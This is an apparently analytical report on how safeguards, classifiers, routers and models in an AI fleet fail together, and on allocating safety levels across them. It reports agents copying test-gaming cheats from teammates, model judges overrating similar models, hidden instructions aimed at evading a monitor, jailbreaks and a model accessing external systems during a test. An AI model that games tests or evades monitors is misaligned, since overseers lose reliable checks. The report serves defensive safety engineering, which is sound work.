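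IEC 61508 estimates b with a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, different technologies, staff training and temperature control. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of b. This value is between 0.5% and 5% for the unit that makes the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. SINTEF criticizes the checklist as too coarse, since engineers can improve the separation between two components without changing b.

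The upper limit of 10% may also be too low. SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian facilities. The facilities' 346 level transmitters had 54 dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught. Three events caused 13 of these failures, and one of those events disabled nine transmitters. Counting every failure in the three events gives a b of 24%. Counting each event as a single pair gives 13%, and a third method gives 18%.

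An AI operator can't use these numbers directly, because IEC (2010) describes the checklist's annex as a method for hardware-related common causes, and a model's failures are mostly systematic. Room temperature, for example, doesn't affect whether the same disguise will get past both a classifier and a model. The formula is still useful if the operator measures b instead of looking it up. In the earlier example of disguised requests, where both safeguards failed on 0.4% of all harmful requests, b would be about 19%, nearly twice the checklist's maximum.

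### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

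Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the number implied by their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, so some mistakes were natural. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The specification didn't cause the shared faults, since an earlier project had already found and fixed its ambiguities. A shared teacher didn't cause them either, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities.

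In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests.

| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
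| Failures of the worst program, in a million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The excess of shared failures is smaller in 2026, at 3.7 times the expected number. This doesn't show that AI programs are more independent than students' programs, because one very bad program raises the number of shared failures that independence predicts. Shared failures were 17 times as common as expected among the Python programs alone, and 155 times as common among the Pascal programs.

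Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle often contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding tools. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

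Majority voting still reduced failures, which averaged 131 per million tests across all 17,296 groups of three programs, compared with 387 for a single program. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. The worst program accounts for more than half of all failures, and the other 47 average about 173 each, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest averaged roughly 416 failures each, close to the 419 inputs that expose the shared geometry mistake. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes. If two of the three programs share a mistake, they win the vote and the group is no better than either of them.

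Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found that voting improves reliability less than it would if programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the possible gain in reliability, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote every program in the group, the figure was below 30%.

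### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

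Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model fails when the first one does. It also matters less for safeguards, which fail together whenever they miss the same request, even if they miss it in different ways. Random guessing is a low baseline for comparison, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

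Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, after correcting for the agreement expected from each model's accuracy. A fleet made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

Similarity matters most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without showing them the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model was about ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues explain that a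 judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. A strong model that checks a weaker model's output for danger may likewise miss dangers that the weaker model also fails to detect.

Buying the checker from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the model's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also old. Still, Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

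If company names are a poor guide, an operator needs another way to find models that differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used file compression to compare models' answers. If two models' answers compress much more tightly together than separately, the answers share patterns. Tieman and Markou measured this for 38 models on open-ended prompts, removed the effect of how often each character appears, and checked how often the same models made the same mistakes on ten other benchmarks.

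Pairs with less in common shared fewer mistakes on all ten, after allowing for capability and similarity in the answers' meaning. The average correlation was weak, at −0.216. Shared mistakes beyond chance were about half as common in the most different fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth. Differences in meaning alone didn't predict shared failures. The method needs few resources and no record of past failures, so it could help an operator choose which pairs to test first.

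### Why pairs don't reveal the all-fail rate

An operator with more than two models or safeguards also needs the all-fail rate, the share of requests on which every one of them fails. Routing cannot bring the fleet's failure rate below the all-fail rate, because if every model gives a harmful answer to a request, the router has no safe model to send it to.

The usual measure of joint failure is the correlation between pairs of models, but this doesn't determine the all-fail rate, the share of requests on which every model fails, for three or more models. Suppose three models each fail on 20 out of 1,000 requests, and each pair shares four failures. If every pair shares the same four, the all-fail rate is 0.4%. If each pair shares a different four, it is zero. The individual failure rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

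Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. This prediction is correct by definition for a pool of two, but it fell further below the measured rate as Chen enlarged the pool.

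A likely explanation is that a few problems defeat nearly everyone. If a share s of problems defeats every model, and each of m models fails independently on a share a of the others, the all-fail rate is

s + (1 − s)aᵐ

Suppose all models fail together on s = 5% of problems, and each fails independently on a = 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of problems. Ten models all fail on 5.0%, and adding more barely changes that. Here s plays the same role as bp, the probability of a common-cause failure in the beta-factor model. Pairwise correlation combines these shared failures with coincidental ones, so it can't show how low the joint failure rate can get as models are added.

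This result is based on only 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the all-fail rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, though all of it is above the predicted 2.3%. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure of all 67 models, and a handful of such mistakes would change the result. Chen also warns that using the wrong type of correlation makes the gap look much larger, about 32-fold. An earlier version of the analysis contained this error.

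Results from other subjects provide some support. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed on the same five (7.9%). For every multiple-choice science question, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. But when Chen turned 79 of these questions into free-response questions, every model failed on the same ten (12.7%). When there are only a few options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, if only by luck.

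### Wrong answers are not failed safeguards

These studies all measure wrong answers or faulty programs. None measures how often a classifier misses the same harmful requests that a model complies with. An operator needs that figure before counting the two as one stronger safeguard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a similar gap in software security. When related models write, defend and test code, they may well share blind spots across all three jobs, but Ghanem says this has not yet been measured directly.

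The exam results could mislead in either direction. A model can refuse any request, and it doesn't need to know chemistry to refuse a chemistry question. In that respect, a harmful request is more like a multiple-choice question than an open one, so a large pool is likely to contain at least one model that refuses. In Bhatti and Vaddina's router experiments, for example, no request defeated all 44 models, though a model can avoid defeat simply because it refuses too much.

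Unlike exam questions, however, attacks are designed to make models fail. Someone who has found a disguise that fools the classifier will try it on the model as well. Some evidence on refusals points to shared weaknesses. The coding agents in the BOBA tests first failed on the same request about eight times as often as chance would predict. The role-play jailbreak for explicit content worked on three Claude models of different sizes and ages, though it failed on two others.

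A reasonable working assumption is that safeguards made by similar methods fail together several times as often as independent ones would. Chen's measured rate is 2.25 times the predicted rate, but that factor shouldn't serve as the estimate because the prediction already allows for the correlation between pairs. The measured rate would exceed a prediction based on full independence by much more.

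Different weaknesses help when safeguards work in sequence, but not when a user can choose between models. An operator that adds a model from a new company to increase diversity may therefore raise the fleet's risk, unless it uses the new model to check the others.

### Shared causes in a fleet

Ghanem suggests a statistic that would suit a model and its classifier, the coincident-failure ratio. It is the observed rate at which both fail, divided by the rate expected if they were independent:

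ratio = P(both fail) / (P(model fails) × P(classifier fails))

A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The ratio is 5.8 in the beta-factor example with b = 10%, and 10 in the example with disguised requests. It can also be below 1 if the classifier is particularly good at catching what the model gets wrong. An operator could build such a classifier by training it on the model's failures.

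The ratio shows that two safeguards fail together, but not why. The table lists the causes of failure that models and safeguards in a fleet are most likely to share, with a way to test for each.

| Shared cause | What can fail together | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Models and classifiers adapted from the same original | Try every attack that works on one against the others, and compare relatives with unrelated models |
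| Training data | Safeguards that learned from the same examples of attacks | Use attacks that a separate team devised after training, and kinds of harm missing from the data |
| Policy text | Every safeguard trained to follow a policy with a gap or an unclear rule | Have outside experts write requests from the hazard, without seeing the policy |
| Classifier | Every path that relies on it | Run the model on each path with requests known to get past the classifier |
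| Router | Every request of a kind that it misjudges, and all traffic if it crashes | Force wrong choices and outages, then measure harmful answers on the paths used |
| Provider | All models and checks from one company, after an outage or update | Switch the company off in a drill, and repeat the joint tests after each update |

A gap in the policy may be the hardest of these to find, since a test written from the same policy has the same gap. In a mild case from the 2026 programming experiment, the specification didn't make clear how to compare certain angles, so some programs that interpreted it differently from the reference program were counted as failures. Ghanem argues that no check against a specification can reveal that the specification is wrong, which leaves finding such errors to whoever is responsible for the requirements.

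Using a different company's model removes only some of the shared causes of failure. According to Ghanem, it changes the training procedure and part of the model's ancestry, but companies still train on much of the same public text. A fixed rule that blocks certain commands shares none of these causes with a model, but it covers only the commands on its list.

A single classifier or router that serves the whole fleet is better treated as a separate component than included in b. SINTEF makes this distinction for a group of shutdown valves that closed too slowly in a fire. One hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and it probably had air in its lines after an overhaul. The event looked like a common-cause failure of the valves, but in principle the hydraulic unit should have its own entry in the calculation. Likewise, if ten models rely on one classifier, the calculation should include that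 classifier once, with its own failure rate, as a component shared by all ten paths.

The test requests must include the conditions in which the safeguards have to work. On one Norwegian facility, all the shutdown valves on the pipes from the seabed closed properly under normal pressure, but none closed at low pressure, when they were needed. Similarly, two safeguards would look excellent on a test set of mostly crude requests even if both miss the disguised ones.

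The grader can also hide shared failures. If it is a language model similar to the classifier and the model under test, it may accept the same harmful answers that they let through, which would make the measured ratio too low. Human experts should grade at least a sample of the unflagged answers.

Diversity also has drawbacks. SINTEF points out that technicians who look after many kinds of equipment become less familiar with each one. An operator with six different classifiers would have to maintain, update and red-team all six, and might do each of these jobs worse than if it had only two.

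### When one failure causes the next

The beta-factor model leaves out cascades, in which one failure causes another. SINTEF notes that common-cause calculations traditionally exclude them, partly because cascades spread between different types of equipment. In a fleet, an ordinary outage could start a cascade if the failed model's traffic moves to a second model, whose monitor then falls behind and lets harmful answers through.

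AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour by reading one another's work. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid also tested how far cheating spreads, using 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. No submission was labelled as accepted.

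When the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the others cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. The cheating spread even though a quarter of each network was immune, but it didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

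In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught nearly all the cheats but did not stop cheating from spreading. It approved only one of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%, which made it an excellent safeguard when judged by accuracy alone. But the rejected submissions stayed in the shared record, where other agents could learn from their code how to pass the faulty test. Of the 172 agents who saw a rejected cheat, 59 went on to cheat.

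An operator whose agents share a workspace should therefore keep rejected work where other agents can't see it. This probably won't remove the problem entirely, because 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates, all honest, fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty.

Warnings worked better than rejection, provided they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. In the large networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. But once a cheat appeared as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Placement also mattered, as a note in the shared record, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

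A mixed fleet might do better than these networks of identical agents, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It could also do worse if a trusted model passes on a weaker model's mistake. An operator can test this by planting one failure in a group of its own agents and counting how many others repeat it, first with the monitors on and then with them off.

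## What would an allocation for a whole fleet look like?

An operator that knows which of its safeguards fail together can decide how much each one has to contribute. For example, a hypothetical fleet has a frontier model, a small model that answers most everyday questions, and an open-weight model from another company, which anyone can download. The operator runs the open-weight model on its own servers. The operator worries about two hazards, serious cyber misuse and bad advice to a person in crisis.

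As in the car rules, the levels run from 0 for QM to 4 for ASIL D and can be added together. A safeguard's level depends on evidence, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past it or how rarely it fails in realistic conversations. On every path, the levels of the independent safeguards must add up to the level the hazard requires.

### Adding up the safeguards

In this example, cyber misuse requires 4, because one successful attack can hurt thousands of people, and crisis advice requires 3. Each hazard has its own classifier, which covers every path. The cyber classifier blocks dangerous requests and answers, and counts for 2. The crisis classifier checks each answer and can replace a bad one with a message written by clinicians, and counts for 1. The model's own training has to provide the remaining 2 for each hazard.

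| | Frontier model | Small model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse: required | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cyber misuse: classifier + refusal | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Crisis advice: required | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Crisis advice: classifier + model's own answer | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Only the frontier model's path passes. The open-weight model's refusals count as 0 because the operator doesn't know how the other company trained it, and because attackers can download a copy and practise on it unobserved.

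Even the frontier path passes only under the car rule. IEC 61508 and the aviation guideline would both count two safeguards at level 2 as a combined level 3, so an operator following either of these more cautious rules would need both safeguards at level 3, or one at level 4.

### Three repairs for the small model

The most direct repair is to train the small model until its refusals count 2. This works however a request reaches the model, including when a user picks the model from a menu. But retraining can change the model's other behavior, so the operator also has to repeat the crisis tests. A model that has learned to refuse anything alarming may refuse to talk to someone who mentions suicide.

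The router could also keep cyber requests away from the small model. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes one such router, SCRouter. For each combination of model and answer length, it predicts how useful and how secure the answer would be. It then sends security-related requests to the safe combinations and the rest to the most useful ones.

If such a router counts as 1, the path totals 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The small model then gives a harmful answer only if the router misroutes the request, the classifier misses it, and the model complies. A 1 would be generous for any of the five routers that Kassem and colleagues tested.

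The operator loses the extra point if the router and the classifier share an underlying model, because both may then fail on the same requests. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes a design that could have this problem. Its router sorts requests by kind of harm and applies a different policy to each. For example, it can block prompts that violate privacy, send those likely to produce misinformation to a more factually accurate model, and log requests for specialised advice. Using a different policy for each hazard makes sense, but if one classification decides both whether to block a request and where to send it, a single mistake defeats both safeguards.

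The third repair is to show that the small model can't do as much harm. If it can't carry out a serious attack even with good tools and its safeguards off, the operator may decide its path needs only 2. The path already has 3, so it passes without any new safeguard.

However, the tests must match how the service uses the model. A small model that takes over half-finished work from a stronger one gains some of the stronger model's ability. It might need only 2 on fresh requests but 3 or 4 after a handover, so the operator should treat the handover as a separate path. With 3 available, that path would pass if it needed 3 but fail if it needed 4.

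This repair doesn't work for crisis advice. Even a weak model can overlook a hint of suicide or reassure someone who needs urgent help, and the person is in as much danger whichever model does it. The small model's path therefore still needs 3 and has only 2.

The router can supply the missing point by sending people who show signs of distress to the frontier model. It has to keep checking throughout the conversation, because the signs may appear late. *RADE* similarly recommends that routing services in general still be able to move to a stronger path after generating an answer, because a cheap path can look adequate at first and turn out not to be.

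The open-weight model is two points short of the requirement on each hazard. Proof of low capability could close the gap for cyber misuse but not for crisis advice, so the operator keeps the model out of the chat service. The model can still sort invoices into 40 categories, with a simple program that discards any output other than a category name. That program meets the full requirement for both hazards by itself, however the model was trained.

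| Path | Cyber misuse | Crisis advice |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Needs 4, has 2 + 2 | Needs 3, has 1 + 2 |
| Small model, fresh requests | Needs 2, has 2 + 1 | Needs 3, has 1 + 1 + 1 (router) |
| Open-weight model, invoices only | The output rule is enough | The output rule is enough |

### Finding the cheapest allocation

Repairing one path at a time produces an allocation that works, but a cheaper one may exist. The general problem is to choose a level for every safeguard so as to

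minimise the total cost of the levels,

subject to: on every path, for every hazard, the independent safeguards add up to at least the required level.

Carmakers face the same problem, and *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, automates it with a tool called HiP-HOPS. Engineers describe how each part can fail and how a failure passes from one part to the next. The tool then works out the smallest combinations of failures that cause each hazard. The levels assigned to the failures in a combination must add up to at least the hazard's level, which gives one inequality per combination. In the fleet, one such combination would be that the router misroutes a request, the classifier misses it, and the small model complies.

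Their example includes an electronic brake pedal with two outputs. If both outputs go silent, the car doesn't brake, which they rate ASIL D (4). A wrong value can make it brake too much or too little, which they rate ASIL A (1). This gives three inequalities:

- first output silent + second output silent ≥ 4
- first output wrong ≥ 1
- first output silent + second output wrong ≥ 1

They set the cost of levels 0 to 4 at 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50. The cheapest solution assigns level 2 to each kind of silence, level 1 to a wrong value on the first output and level 0 to a wrong value on the second, for a total cost of 50. The other four candidates cost 60 or 70.

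Applying the same costs to the whole fleet gives an awkward result. Suppose all three models need 4 for cyber misuse and share one classifier, which the operator pays for once.

| Classifier's level | Level of each model's refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 150 |
| 1 | 3 | 130 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 70 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 |

The minimum allocation relies entirely on the classifier. The car rules allow this, as a split into D and QM, and it looks better with every model the operator adds. But a single way around the classifier would open every path, and the operator in this example has no evidence that a trained classifier can reach 4. The calculation therefore needs a limit on what each safeguard can achieve. With a limit of 2 for anything trained, the minimum is 80, and the open-weight model must also reach 2.

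The best allocation also depends on the cost assigned to each level. In *Exploring the Impact of Different Cost Heuristics*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues tried two sets of costs on a model of the brake for one wheel. The first set, based on an idea from a LinkedIn group on ISO 26262, made the step from B to C the most expensive, and the best allocation gave 2 to each of two redundant parts. The second made the first step above QM the most expensive, and the best allocations gave 4 to one part and 0 to its partner. An AI operator would have to estimate its own costs, and a rough estimate could change which safeguard gets the stricter requirement.

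### Why the options multiply

Each level has five possible values, so n levels give 5ⁿ combinations. The one-wheel model has 24 ways for parts to fail, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, by Parker, Godof and colleagues, describes a four-wheel version with 60 ways for parts to fail, which gives about 9 × 10⁴¹. An allocation for that version must also satisfy 11,573 inequalities, because so many combinations of failures can cause one of its six hazards.

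The example fleet has only ten levels to set: two for each of the three models, one for each classifier, and one for the router on each hazard. A computer can check all 10 million combinations. With six models and five hazards, there would be 40 levels and about 9 × 10²⁷ combinations.

Parker and colleagues use tabu search, which looks at only a small part of this space. It starts from an allocation that meets every requirement and repeatedly lowers whichever level saves the most money when lowered. When it can't lower any level without breaking a requirement, it raises the one that is cheapest to raise and continues. It keeps a list of recent moves so that it doesn't undo them straight away.

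Tabu search may miss the cheapest allocation, so *Automated Decomposition and Allocation of Automotive Safety Integrity Levels Using Exact Solvers* (Murashkin, Silva Azevedo and colleagues, 2015) uses methods that find every optimal one, though these can be very slow. *An Overview of the Approaches for Automotive Safety Integrity Levels Allocation* (Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with costs that rise evenly from level to level, one exact solver took 18.9 hours on the four-wheel model and another took 13.3 days. Tabu search took about four seconds.

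In the more recent *ASIL-Decomposition Based Resource Allocation Optimization for Automotive E/E Architectures*, Zaheri and Reuss (2025) assign software to processors while splitting safety requirements, and they forbid redundant parts of one task from sharing a processor. A fleet operator could similarly forbid crediting two safeguards separately if they share a base model. On randomly generated examples, their method found the exact minimum, which a genetic algorithm did not, though solving took longer as the number of tasks grew.

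For the example's two chat models, the hand-made allocation costs 100 by the brake study's figures, and the cheapest allocation under the ceiling of 2 costs 80. Half of the saving comes from no longer counting the small model's cyber refusals, since the classifier alone supplies the 2 needed on that model's path. The other half comes from raising the crisis classifier to 2, so that each model needs only 1 for its own crisis answers and the router needs nothing.

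The stronger crisis classifier is attractive even if the frontier model stays at level 2. Raising the classifier by one level costs 10, the same as raising the router by one, and it protects people whichever path the router sends them down. The search is useful for finding such options, but it takes every level and cost as given. In a fleet, most of the work would be finding out whether a safeguard really deserves its level of 1 or 2.

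### Keeping the allocation valid

The allocation can fail when requests take new paths through the fleet, even if no safeguard gets worse. Carmakers have a similar problem when they use the same parts in several versions of a product. In *Automatic Allocation of Safety Requirements to Components of a Software Product Line*, de Oliveira, Papadopoulos and colleagues analysed a system that brakes all four wheels, only the front ones or only the rear ones. They rated a loss of the rear brakes ASIL C in the four-wheel version, but the stricter ASIL D when no other wheels brake. A part used in several versions has to meet the highest level it is assigned in any of them.

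The three versions cost 520, 460 and 470 when the tool allocated levels for each alone. A set of parts good enough for all three cost 730. A joint search might have found a cheaper set, since the tool optimised each version separately and then took the highest levels.

In a fleet, the versions are conditions such as normal operation, a usage limit or an outage. The small model is like the rear brakes, because more depends on it when the frontier model is unavailable. The table starts from the hand-made allocation, in which the crisis classifier counts as 1.

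| Change | Effect in the example | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable small model replaces the old one | The cyber requirement may return to 4, and the path has at most 3 | Capability, refusals, crisis answers, handovers, and failures shared with the classifiers |
| A user reaches the frontier model's limit | The router can't forward a person in crisis, so the path has 2 and needs 3 | The fallback path without the router's point |
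| The frontier model's provider has an outage | Every user is in that position, and any classifier from the same provider may fail too | Which models may stand in, and which safeguards still work |
| Developers get an API that lets them name the model | The router's point disappears for them | Every hazard on the new path |

Replacing the small model is the change most likely to create a problem that an operator misses. If the new model can carry out a serious attack, the argument for requiring only 2 no longer holds, even if the new model refuses as reliably as the old one. An operator that checks only refusal rates would not detect this.

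The operator can exempt conversations that show signs of distress from usage limits, provided it keeps some capacity free on the frontier model. This isn't possible during an outage. The small model's path still has the 3 it needs if the crisis classifier is at 2. Without that classifier, the service should answer people in distress with a fixed message and a helpline number. Moving the chat traffic to the open-weight model would keep the service running, but that path fails both requirements.

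A new fallback model needs its own tests, because it can change what an attack achieves. Bhatti and Vaddina used a simulated controller to test hidden instructions written to make GPT-5.4 less likely to notice an attack. The instructions raised the estimated harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others.

Adding a seventh model to a fleet of six creates 12 new handovers to test. The software can handle the extra analysis, since the tool for product lines analysed 72 versions of the braking system in under five minutes, but collecting the evidence takes far longer. Recording which model version and which tests each level relies on would help staff see which levels a change has made obsolete.

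### One level for every model?

The simpler policy is to hold every model to the highest level for every hazard. In the example, both chat models would need to reach level 4 for cyber misuse and for crisis advice without help from the router. Every safeguard would have to reach level 2, which would cost 120, compared with 80 for the cheapest tailored allocation.

The gap is much wider in the four-wheel braking system. Holding all 60 failure modes to ASIL D would cost 3,000 by Parker and colleagues' figures. Their search brought this down to 1,020 with one level for each component, as ISO 26262 expects, and to 840 with a separate level for each failure mode. The last approach corresponds to grading an AI model separately for each hazard.

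These figures overstate the benefit of tailoring because they leave out the cost of proving that parts are independent. Parker and colleagues admit that this cost is probably not negligible, but argue that it must be well below the savings, since companies decompose requirements to save money. That may be true of brakes, but for a model and a classifier, the proof takes thousands of harmful requests and has to be repeated when either changes, so it could easily cost more than it saves.

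Uniform requirements are also easier to maintain. Any chat model can take over from any other during an outage, and nobody has to prove that a model is too weak to be dangerous. ZVEI points out that in cars, developing all the software to the highest level also improves the parts with no safety role, so the system is available more of the time.

On the other hand, strict requirements for every model can make the service less useful, because the models that do the least harm may also refuse more harmless requests. The small model may lose much of its price advantage if it needs the same safeguards as the frontier model. An outside model has to meet the same requirements, which may be impossible if the operator can't retrain it.

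A strong classifier on every path is one way to meet a uniform requirement, and it doesn't need full compute on every message. Xue and colleagues describe SafeRoute, which sends easy inputs to a small safety classifier and only hard inputs to a large one. As with other two-stage screening, all the parts together count as one safeguard.

The better policy depends on the hazard. For crisis advice, requiring 3 on every chat path makes sense, because a weaker model does no less harm and people may need help during an outage. For cyber misuse, tailoring the requirement is worthwhile if the small model is clearly incapable of a serious attack and the operator retests it after every change. An operator without the staff to retest that often should require 4 on every path.

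## What do developers and laws require of a fleet today?

The main laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) don't require an operator to draw up an allocation of safety requirements across its fleet. Like the developers' own frameworks, these laws mostly deal with one model at a time, which leaves gaps when a request moves from one model to another.

### Developers grade models

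OpenAI grades its models by how much they could add to severe harm. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing such harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* applies the rule for High capability to "covered systems", which would allow OpenAI to assess a whole service, but the grades it publishes are for models.

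OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. API models with either grade get additional automated safeguards. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has different safeguards, so the same grade can mean different protection in the API and in Codex. A grade below High justifies leaving these safeguards off only if it also covers what the model can do after taking over a task from another model.

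These rules may have changed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, has three risk tiers. A model is in tier 2 for cyber offence if it gives small organisations substantial help in scaling up attacks. It is in tier 3 if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The tiers take tools into account but not a second model, so two tier 1 models could in principle do tier 2 damage together while both stay in tier 1.

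For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI thinks monitoring the running system may work better than testing the model before release. Monitoring may also work better for routing, since testing one model can't show which model the router will send people to.

Anthropic comes closer to assessing a fleet because its risk reports partly cover the whole set of models in use, though its scaling policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. Google's framework also ties safeguards to capability, defining "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, which Google may since have replaced.

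Testing the routed service as users experience it would be more informative than any of these grades. OpenAI's tests without the surrounding safeguards and Anthropic's launch chart for Fable 5 don't show how often the fleet as a whole gives harmful answers to harmful requests. The companies may have measured this privately. If not, they could send their existing test requests through the finished product and count the harmful answers from all the models.

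### How the laws treat old, small and fallback models

Three American states have similar laws on frontier models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. The first parts of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also take effect then, and the rest follow a year later.

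The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. Providers can show that they comply by using the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
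| Small models | Exempt below the threshold | Fewer duties if "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |
| Older models | New transparency report only if substantially modified | Enforcement from 2027 instead of 2026 |
| New fallback between existing models | No specific duty | Updated report if the change undermines the safety case |
| Gateway that only passes requests on | Not a frontier developer | Not the provider of the models |

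### The state laws

Under the state laws, a frontier developer is anyone who trained a model above the threshold. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

California deliberately excluded smaller models from its law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their exclusion among the amendments to the bill, and the law states that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents with these models but don't require it.

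It can be hard to tell which models in a fleet are exempt. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a large model's compute counts toward a small model adapted from it. The definition doesn't mention distillation from a large model into a new small one. Developers also rarely publish how much compute they used, so an outsider can't easily check whether a model like GPT-5.6 Luna is covered.

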